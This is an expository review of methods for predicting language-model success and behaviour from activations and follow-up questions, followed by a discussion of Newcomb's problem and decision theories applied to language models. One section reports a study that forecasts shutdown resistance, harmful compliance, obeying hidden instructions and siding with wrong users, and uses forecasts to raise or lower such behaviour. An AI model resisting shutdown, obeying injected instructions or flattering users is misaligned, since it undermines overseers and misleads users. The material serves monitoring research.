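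Even imperfect probes can save money when several models are available. Lugoloobi and colleagues send each question to the model with the highest value of $\hat p_i - \lambda c_i$, where $\hat p_i$ is the probe's estimate of model $i$'s chance of success, $c_i$ is that model's average cost, and $\lambda$ is how much the user cares about cost. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a model with a 0.90 chance of success and a cost of 0.2 scores 0.88, while one with a 0.95 chance and a cost of 1 scores 0.85, so the question goes to the first. On the MATH benchmark, this rule matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. Every candidate model still has to process the question before its probe can make a forecast.

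### Estimating spread without sampling

Semantic entropy, the spread of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning, normally takes about ten samples to measure. Kossen and colleagues use a linear probe to estimate it from a single pass. For each training question, they record an activation and measure the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers. They then split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that minimises the total squared distance between each question's entropy and its group's average. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.2 and 1.6, the threshold falls between 0.50 and 1.2. They train the probe to predict the high or low label from the activation.

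The probe can use the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or at the end of a single answer. Either way, the sampling happens only during training. Training needs no answer key, because the labels come only from the model's own answers.

Kossen and colleagues found that these probes detected wrong answers on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained directly on correctness. They attribute this to entropy being a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. The probes performed worse than methods that draw the ten samples. Like semantic entropy itself, they also miss false answers that the model gives every time.

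### Forecasting behaviour during the reasoning

Activations can also predict what a model will choose to do. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) studied six behaviours in four reasoning models. Three were tested with multiple-choice questions: preferring a small immediate reward, seeking wealth and resisting shutdown. The others were complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a text, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Across ten sampled responses per prompt, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others, depending on the model and the behaviour.

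To find out when the outcome becomes settled, they cut each response after every sentence and let the model continue many times from that point. If $p$ is the prompt, $r_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ sentences of the response, and $B_m$ is 1 when continuation $m$ ends in the behaviour, then

$$\bar B(p, r_{1:k}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B_m$$

Every partial response, or *prefix*, therefore has its own probability of ending in the behaviour. Raghu and colleagues treat this probability as the correct forecast at each step of an agent's run.

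Small differences in the wording of a model's reasoning can greatly change the probability of a behaviour. In one example, a distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with a harmful request 70% of the time when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", compared with 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". If these were the only two openings and were equally likely, the best forecast before the first word would be 55%, with an expected Brier score of 0.248. Someone who had seen the opening could get 0.225.

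Resampling takes far too much computation to use on live traffic. A 40-sentence response needs 400 continuations at ten per sentence. Kortukov and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to predict $\bar B$ from the activation at the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts per behaviour to train it and another 100 to test it. The average error was about 20 to 30 percentage points for the multiple-choice behaviours and typically 10 to 20 for the others. Some of this error is noise in the labels, since a share based on ten continuations is off by 12 points on average when the true probability is 50%.

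The probe correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more or less than 50% likely in 64% to 91% of cases. That range is hard to interpret without base rates. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its responses, so always forecasting the other option would be right about 92% of the time. In every setting, the probe's average error was well below that of a constant forecast of the mean, which is better evidence of its predictive ability.

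Kortukov and colleagues also distinguish features that predict a behaviour from features that detect one already present in the text. They trained a second probe the same way, but only on activations from final answers, where a refusal or a flattering verdict has already appeared. This probe was much worse than the first at forecasting the behaviour from early in the reasoning, but the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer. A monitor trained on finished refusals therefore can't be relied on to give early warning of one. It is less certain that the model represents the two kinds of feature separately, because the second probe was not trained on any reasoning text, and a probe can fail on unfamiliar text even if the relevant feature is the same.

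The forecasts were good enough to use for changing the models' behaviour. At each step, Kortukov and colleagues generated ten candidate sentences and kept the one with the highest or lowest forecast. This time the forecasts came from a small neural network instead of a linear probe. Without this selection, the distilled DeepSeek model preferred the small immediate reward in 46% of responses. Selecting sentences this way lowered the rate to 5% or raised it to 89%.

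### Follow-up questions in place of activations

Outsiders can't get the activations of closed models. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use the model's replies to extra questions instead. After the model has answered, they ask it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" Each question gets its own separate reply. The features are

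$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

where $x$ is the original question, $a$ is the model's answer and $q_j$ is follow-up question $j$. A linear predictor then learns from past results how to weight these probabilities, along with the model's stated confidence before and after answering.

This differs from trusting a self-report, because the replies don't have to be true. If a model says "yes" to a question more often when it is wrong, that question gets a negative weight. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether two closed models had answered correctly.

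| Task and model | Confidence after answering | Semantic entropy | All follow-up features |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| School maths, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Programming contests, GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Programming contests, GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

On open-ended questions to Llama 3 models, whose activations are available, the follow-up features often beat a linear predictor that used the activations. They also transferred better between datasets. When Sam and colleagues trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on another with Llama 3 70B, the follow-up features scored 0.90 in one direction and 0.79 in the other, while the activation method scored 0.49 and 0.50. But the single question about confidence scored 0.80 and 0.78 on its own, so the other questions added almost nothing in the second direction. The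 activation method's failure is surprising because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes transferred well between sets of factual questions. A different choice of layer, token or training data might have narrowed the gap.

The method works only after the model has answered, so it can't replace a forecast made from the question. It also needs token probabilities, which some providers withhold. Sam and colleagues found that estimating the probabilities from repeated samples lowered AUROC by less than two points in a test with GPT-3.5. But with ten samples for each of 50 questions, checking one answer takes 500 short replies.

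### Question difficulty or the model's own state?

A probe that predicts failure on a history question may have detected only that the question is about history, a subject in which the model may be weak. The question's format can also help the probe, because a question with two possible answers is easier to guess than an open one. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that such shortcuts inflate many published results. To measure the effect, they give a text-only predictor the question's embedding from sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that knows very little about the world, so whatever the predictor can tell about Llama 3 8B must come from the question. They then remove the shortcuts they can identify and test again.

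| Dataset | Text only | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, topics not in training | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, topics not in training | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The objection is largely right about the headline figures. On ParaRel, the text alone gives 0.83, and the activations add only 0.06. But the activations do better than the text in every row, and on ParaRel and HotpotQA their lead grows when the shortcuts are removed. The size of the lead also depends on how strong the text-only predictor is, and sBERT is weak. The text-based assessors that beat most of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes on familiar trivia used a much larger embedding model.

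*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, the activations of a different language model that has processed the same question. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's success as well as Qwen's own do, the signal isn't specific to Qwen. In tests on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, another model's activations mostly predicted success as well as the model's own. On factual questions, only Gemma's own activations had a small advantage, and on maths no model's did.

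Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference, since any two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. They tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target's own activations now had a consistent advantage on factual questions, which was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. There was still no advantage on maths questions. They conclude that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, whereas any capable reader can tell how hard a maths problem is.

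The advantage is small. In a version of the test that added a fourth model, the published differences on TriviaQA were 0.015 to 0.034, and the accompanying percentages imply that the target's own probes scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions. The choice of questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's activations show that Llama knows an answer, that normally suggests Qwen knows it too, but on these questions it means Qwen doesn't. The result is evidence that activations contain information specific to each model, but it doesn't show that this information is much use for prediction.

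One reply to the objection is that probes measure more than how hard a question is for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues had difficulty ratings based on students' results in the same maths competitions. Probes recovered these ratings from the activations with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the ratings did. Human difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the text of the questions might still be enough to predict the failures, because an assessor trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results would also learn what is difficult for that model.

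The source of a probe's signal matters more for judging a particular run than for deciding whether to send a question to a model, where it matters only if it makes the forecast fail on new topics. Kortukov and colleagues' sentence selection is evidence that probes can judge particular runs, since a probe that had learned only about the prompt would have given all ten candidates the same forecast. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) instead tests predictions of correctness, in a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, among responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features of the text did about as well across questions, but some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question. The test included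 only 45 wrong answers, and its result contrasts with the near-chance results within tasks that Bulut and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report.

Neither positive result shows that the forecasts required activations. The candidate sentences differed in their words as well as their activations, and Kortukov and colleagues compared their probe only with random and constant forecasts. Training a language model on the text of the same prefixes, with the same labels, would show how much of the forecast can be made without access to activations.

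## What a predictor in Newcomb's problem must get right

Someone who only wants to anticipate a model's choice can judge a predictor by how often it is right, but more is needed when the agent knows about the prediction and has a payoff that depends on it. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The predictor has already made its forecast and left. The agent knows all this, including how accurate the predictor is, and can take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

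### Two arguments and a threshold

*Evidential decision theory* ranks each action by the payoff an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) applies both to a predictor that is right 90% of the time. An evidential agent expects $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both, so it takes one. A causal agent reasons that it can't change what is already in the closed box, so it takes both, which pays $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty.

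The evidential calculation depends on two hit rates. Let $r_1$ be the share of one-boxers that the predictor forecasts correctly, and $r_2$ the share of two-boxers. In thousands of dollars, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{one box: } 1000\,r_1 \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1000\,(1-r_2) + 1$$

so an evidential agent takes one box when

$$r_1 + r_2 - 1 > 0.001$$

The left-hand side is the *prediction gap*. It equals $r_1 - (1-r_2)$, which is how much more often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for agents that one-box than for agents that two-box. It is 0 when the forecasts are unrelated to the choices and 1 when they are never wrong. If the two hit rates are equal, the inequality holds when accuracy is above 50.05%. A causal agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

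Cases can look odd when a predictor's hit rates differ for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal considers a predictor that is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The opaque box is then full for 20% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers, a gap of 0.1. Because of this gap, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box, even though it is probably empty.

The threshold is the value of the open box divided by the value of the closed one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, simulated the problem with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The threshold is then 0.1, which means an accuracy of 55% when the hit rates are equal. Their agent chooses a probability $p$ of one-boxing, and a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ forecasts one-boxing with probability

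$$p\,(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)$$

The simulated agent always one-boxed when $\alpha$ was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. The agent already had the payoffs and the accuracy, so the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how agents behave.

Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts this, and describes an experiment that Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice, and that 92% of one-boxers but only 17% of two-boxers had found 250 points in the closed box. The open box held 20 points. The claimed gap between these rates was 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.08, and 65% of the participants took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule based on each person's earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of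 one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal notes, however, that the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were only about a dollar.

### Which measures detect the gap?

The table compares five ways of predicting an agent that one-boxes 95% of the time.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxing | Right about two-boxing | Accuracy | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts one box | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
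| Independent run of the agent | 95% | 5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| Weak but informative | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0.02 |
| Cautious about forecasting one box | 60% | 90% | 61.5% | 0.50 |
| Copy with the same random draws | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Ranking predictors by *accuracy* puts them in almost the wrong order. The predictor that always forecasts one box is right 95% of the time, yet it gives an evidential agent no reason to one-box, because the closed box is full whatever the agent does. A predictor that is right 51% of the time gives the agent sufficient reason to one-box. According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi made a similar point in 1975, that high overall accuracy doesn't imply high accuracy for both choices.

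The *agreement rate* has the same weakness. If the agent one-boxes with a fixed probability $p$ and the predictor copies the result of an independent run, then $r_1 = p$ and $r_2 = 1-p$, so the gap is 0 for every $p$. But the agent's average payoff in thousands of dollars is $1000p + (1-p)$, which rises from 500.5 when $p$ is 0.5 to 950.05 when $p$ is 0.95. An agent that could set its own probability in advance should set it to 1, even though its choice on any one run is no evidence about what is in the box. Aryal and colleagues' agent does set its own probability, and their predictor reads that probability rather than the action, so their threshold holds even though a "perfect" predictor in their simulation would match an agent with $p = 0.5$ only half the time.

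The gap reappears when the forecasts cover agents with different probabilities. If the predictor uses one independent run of each agent, the gap over the whole group is

$$r_1 + r_2 - 1 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability. If half the agents one-box 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, the gap is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. For each agent separately it is still 0, just as a high pooled AUROC can hide a within-task AUROC of 0.5.

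*AUROC* is more useful here because it compares the two kinds of choice directly. Its curve plots $r_1$ against $1-r_2$ for every cut-off, so the prediction gap is the curve's height above the diagonal. If that height never exceeds $m$, the curve lies on or below a line $m$ above the diagonal, and the area under it is at most $1-(1-m)^2/2$. An AUROC of $a$ therefore guarantees that some cut-off has a gap of at least

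$$1 - \sqrt{2(1-a)}$$

The guaranteed gap is about 0.05 for an AUROC of 0.55 and 0.23 for 0.7. Even an AUROC of 0.501 is just enough for the standard payoffs. A within-task AUROC of 0.55 is little use for deciding which runs to stop, but it would be more than enough for Newcomb's predictor. To guarantee this gap, the predictor must use the right cut-off, and the AUROC must compare choices by the same agent in the same situation. In that comparison, a probe that reads activations before any output has a gap of 0.

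*Calibration* alone does not guarantee a gap above zero, since a constant forecast of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated for this agent. The predictor also needs resolution. If a calibrated predictor with forecast $f$ predicts one box with probability $f$, the formula above applies with $f$ in place of $p$. The gap then exactly equals the Brier skill score, the share of a constant forecast's error that the predictor removes. Assessor A from the ten-question example has a skill score of 0.17, so its gap would be 0.17 if "right" meant one-boxing. Using a cut-off of 0.5 instead would raise the gap to 0.42.

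*Token entropy* limits how accurate a predictor can be, but it doesn't determine the gap. An agent that one-boxes 95% of the time has the same entropy over its two choices, 0.20, as one that two-boxes 95% of the time. A group of agents that all one-box 90% of the time has the same average entropy as the mixed group described earlier, but a predictor using independent runs has a gap of 0 in the uniform group and 0.64 in the mixed one. When the entropy is zero, the gap can't be measured, because an agent that always one-boxes, for example, leaves no record of what the predictor would forecast for a two-boxer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the equivalent problem for the agent: calculating the expected payoff of an action it knows it won't take means dividing zero by zero.

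*Forecasts of correctness* are useful only if there is a standard for what counts as correct, and philosophers disagree about which choice is correct in Newcomb's problem. If an evaluator marks one-boxing as correct, forecasting correctness is the same as forecasting the choice, because there are only two options. If the evaluator instead grades the agent's reasoning, an essay defending either choice could score well, so a high score wouldn't show which choice the agent made.

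Measuring a small gap takes a lot of data. If both hit rates are near one half and the agent one-boxes 95% of the time, a tester would need about 8,000 runs to distinguish a gap of 0.05 from zero, because only about 400 of those runs would end in two-boxing.

### Accuracy given everything the agent knows

A predictor's record with other agents may not apply to the one now choosing. Neal therefore makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that the stated accuracy $R$ still holds after the agent takes account of everything it knows, $B$:

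$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{one box}, B) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{both boxes}, B) = R$$

Neal's example of a statistical predictor shows how this can fail. The predictor sorts people into two groups using ordinary facts such as age, education or place of birth. From past choices, it knows that 5% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller group take one box. It fills the closed box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group, which makes it right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. These figures imply the following average payoffs:

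| Group | Share of people | Take one box | Closed box full | One-boxers receive | Two-boxers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

The prediction gap is 0.54 for someone who doesn't know their own group. It falls to 0 if they know their group and how the predictor treats it, because within each group the closed box is full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers.

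An agent that knows its group but not what people in that group tend to choose is an intermediate case. Neal calculates what such an agent should believe when the stated accuracy is 0.7, the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, and the agent starts with no idea which choice is common in either. It should give the predictor a 0.72 chance of being right if it is in the larger group and 0.63 if it is in the smaller. Neal's condition fails here, but evidential reasoning still favours one-boxing. The same holds in Neal's most lopsided example, in which an agent in the smaller group should give the predictor a 0.77 chance of being right if it one-boxes and only 0.29 if it two-boxes. The chance that the predictor expected one-boxing is then 0.77 if the agent one-boxes and 0.71 if it two-boxes, a gap of 0.06 in favour of one-boxing. Neal's condition is therefore stricter than an evidential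 argument for one-boxing requires.

Random choices raise the same issue, and a language model's choices usually have a random element. Neal imagines that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time, whether the participant takes one box or two. But a participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one box, and its actual choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast.

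If an agent doesn't know its own probability, however, each choice is evidence of what that probability is, and the variance formula applies to the agent's own uncertainty. If its best estimate is 50% and the predictor uses one independent run, a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points is enough to reach the threshold. Few current models are likely to estimate their own probabilities that precisely, judging by the large errors in the self-forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected.

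### The tickle defence

The *smoking lesion problem* suggests that evidential agents can go wrong by treating their choices as evidence. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and people without the lesion have a 1% risk of the cancer. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. Simple evidential reasoning leads it not to smoke, since smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Most philosophers think it should smoke, because abstaining can't remove a lesion.

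The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential theory by pointing out that the lesion works through a desire, or "tickle", which the agent can notice before it acts. Once the agent knows it has the desire, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so an evidential agent can smoke too.

The same reasoning can change the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor measures which choice an agent initially leans towards, and 80% of agents follow their leaning, so the predictor is right 80% of the time. But an agent that notices it leans towards taking only the closed box knows that box is full, whatever it finally does. The prediction gap given that knowledge is 0, so under evidential theory the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence leads to a version of evidential theory under which agents smoke and take both boxes.

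Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential theory, replies that such a case isn't a genuine Newcomb problem. He also argues that the tickle defence fails when the choice and the prediction share a process of deliberation rather than an inclination. An agent can't observe where its deliberation will end until it has decided, so it still learns something by deciding. Some philosophers had also used mathematical models of deliberation to argue against the defence, but Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues that rational deliberation, properly understood, leads to processes for which it works.

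For a language model, this dispute depends partly on whether the model can report what the predictor has read. Probes often find information about whether a model will succeed that its stated confidence leaves out. If the same is true of its choices, a predictor that reads activations could rely on a leaning that the model can't detect. The model would then have no tickle to reason from, so its choice would still be evidence of what was predicted.

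### Statistical predictors and the case for both boxes

Neal argues that an agent should take both boxes whenever the predictor relies on statistics about groups. Neal starts with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone accepts the causal answer, and changes it step by step into Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the lesion affects people's decision rule instead of their desires. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to reason causally and people without it evidentially. The agent can't detect the lesion from a tickle before deciding. Neal thinks the agent should still smoke, because it either has the lesion or doesn't. Ahmed calls such cases absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking should also cause it among people who have never heard of the correlation, for whom the two decision rules recommend the same choice. Neal replies that we can imagine a population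 where everyone has heard of it.

Neal then considers an *impersonal* version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's closed box if most of the population would one-box and leaves all the closed boxes empty otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who considers themselves typical and thinks the two shares are equally likely should believe, after one-boxing, that the closed box is full with probability 0.8. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. But everyone's closed box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

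This pattern also appears in each group with the group-based predictor. One-boxers are richer overall ($770,000 against $231,000), but two-boxers do better in both groups. The overall difference arises because 73% of one-boxers belong to the favoured smaller group, compared with 11% of two-boxers, though taking one box doesn't move anyone into it.

Evidentialists have two replies. The first is to ask two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?", meaning that an agent with no evidence about its group has no reason to expect to be an exception to the averages in the bottom row. The second responds to the argument that an agent should take both boxes without learning its group, because it would take both whichever group it turned out to belong to. Ahmed answers that choosing before learning the group and choosing afterwards are different problems, because the agent's choice is a sign of what is in the box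 only before it learns its group. Treating this difference as irrelevant would presuppose that evidential theory is wrong.

Ahmed's position is consistent, so the payoffs alone can't refute it. Neal's argument is strongest against someone who would smoke even when the lesion affects the decision rule, because that person accepts that a choice can be bad news without being a mistake. An evidentialist who would abstain in that case can still one-box. Neal suggests focusing the debate on the lesion case because it is simpler than Newcomb's problem.

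### Simulators and the case for one box

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail to be right about them 99.99% of the time. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell whether it was the real participant. The participant and the simulation should therefore each think there is a one-half chance that they are the simulation.

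Causal theory now also recommends one box, because the agent's present choice may be the one that fills the box. If the agent is the real participant, one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The expected gain is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500, however accurate the predictor is. Over both runs the gain is $999,000, which is also how much the average payoff rises when an agent facing an independent run of itself switches from always two-boxing to always one-boxing. The prediction gap in that case is 0, so the gap is the wrong test of a predictor that runs the agent.

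This argument assumes that a simulated participant wants the real one to get the money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to want this, but the two theories disagree again for an agent that cares only about its own fate. Someone who is sure they are conscious and believes that simulations can't be will conclude that they are the real participant. Neal would treat that case like statistical prediction.

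When a predictor runs several simulations of an agent and follows the majority, always one-boxing is not quite the best policy. With three simulations, the agent does best to one-box with probability 0.99983, because a rare two-box choice by one simulation doesn't change the majority. The average payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always one-boxing. Neal uses this difference to show that agents needn't treat all their copies as one person who must always choose alike.

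A digital agent is much easier to simulate than a person. Neal notes that a predictor could copy it, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster computer, and predict it perfectly. Neal is unsure whether the right choice for people carries over to such an agent, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs amount to one conscious being or two. But the causal calculation requires only that the agent cares about the payoff and can't tell which run it is in. A language model that receives exactly the same prompt in both runs has no evidence about which one it is in.

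### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares reject both standard theories. In *functional decision theory*, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that other things may depend on the same function. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. An imperfect predictor weakens this dependence without removing it. Their agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it still smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion isn't a model of anyone's decision.

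They support the distinction with a thought experiment about binding promises. A causal agent would commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, because the commitment would make a full box more likely. It would refuse to commit itself to not smoking, because that would not make cancer less likely.

Neal replies that their theory assumes a predictor with an accurate model of the agent, which a statistical predictor lacks. If functional theory recommends two-boxing against a statistical predictor, its followers end up as poor as those of causal theory. If it recommends one-boxing, the agent has to imagine that if it chose differently now, past participants would have chosen differently too, which Neal calls extravagant. Against a predictor that simulates the agent, Neal considers functional theory unnecessary because causal theory already recommends one-boxing.

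The promise test supports what Neal says about people. A predictor that uses only age and place of birth would not detect a private promise to one-box, so making the promise would not cause the box to be filled. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own test, such a predictor resembles the lesion.

Language models are a harder case for Neal, because a predictor's records may come from the target model itself. If the same weights produced both the past choices and the present one, it is less far-fetched to suppose that the records would have been different if the decision were different. That supports one-boxing under functional decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory would still take both boxes if it were sure that the records were complete. It may not be sure, because a tester who is still collecting records could use the same prompt, and the predictor might then learn from the present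 run. Neither argument applies to a predictor that relies only on other models' average rate of one-boxing, since that rate would be the same whatever the target model did.
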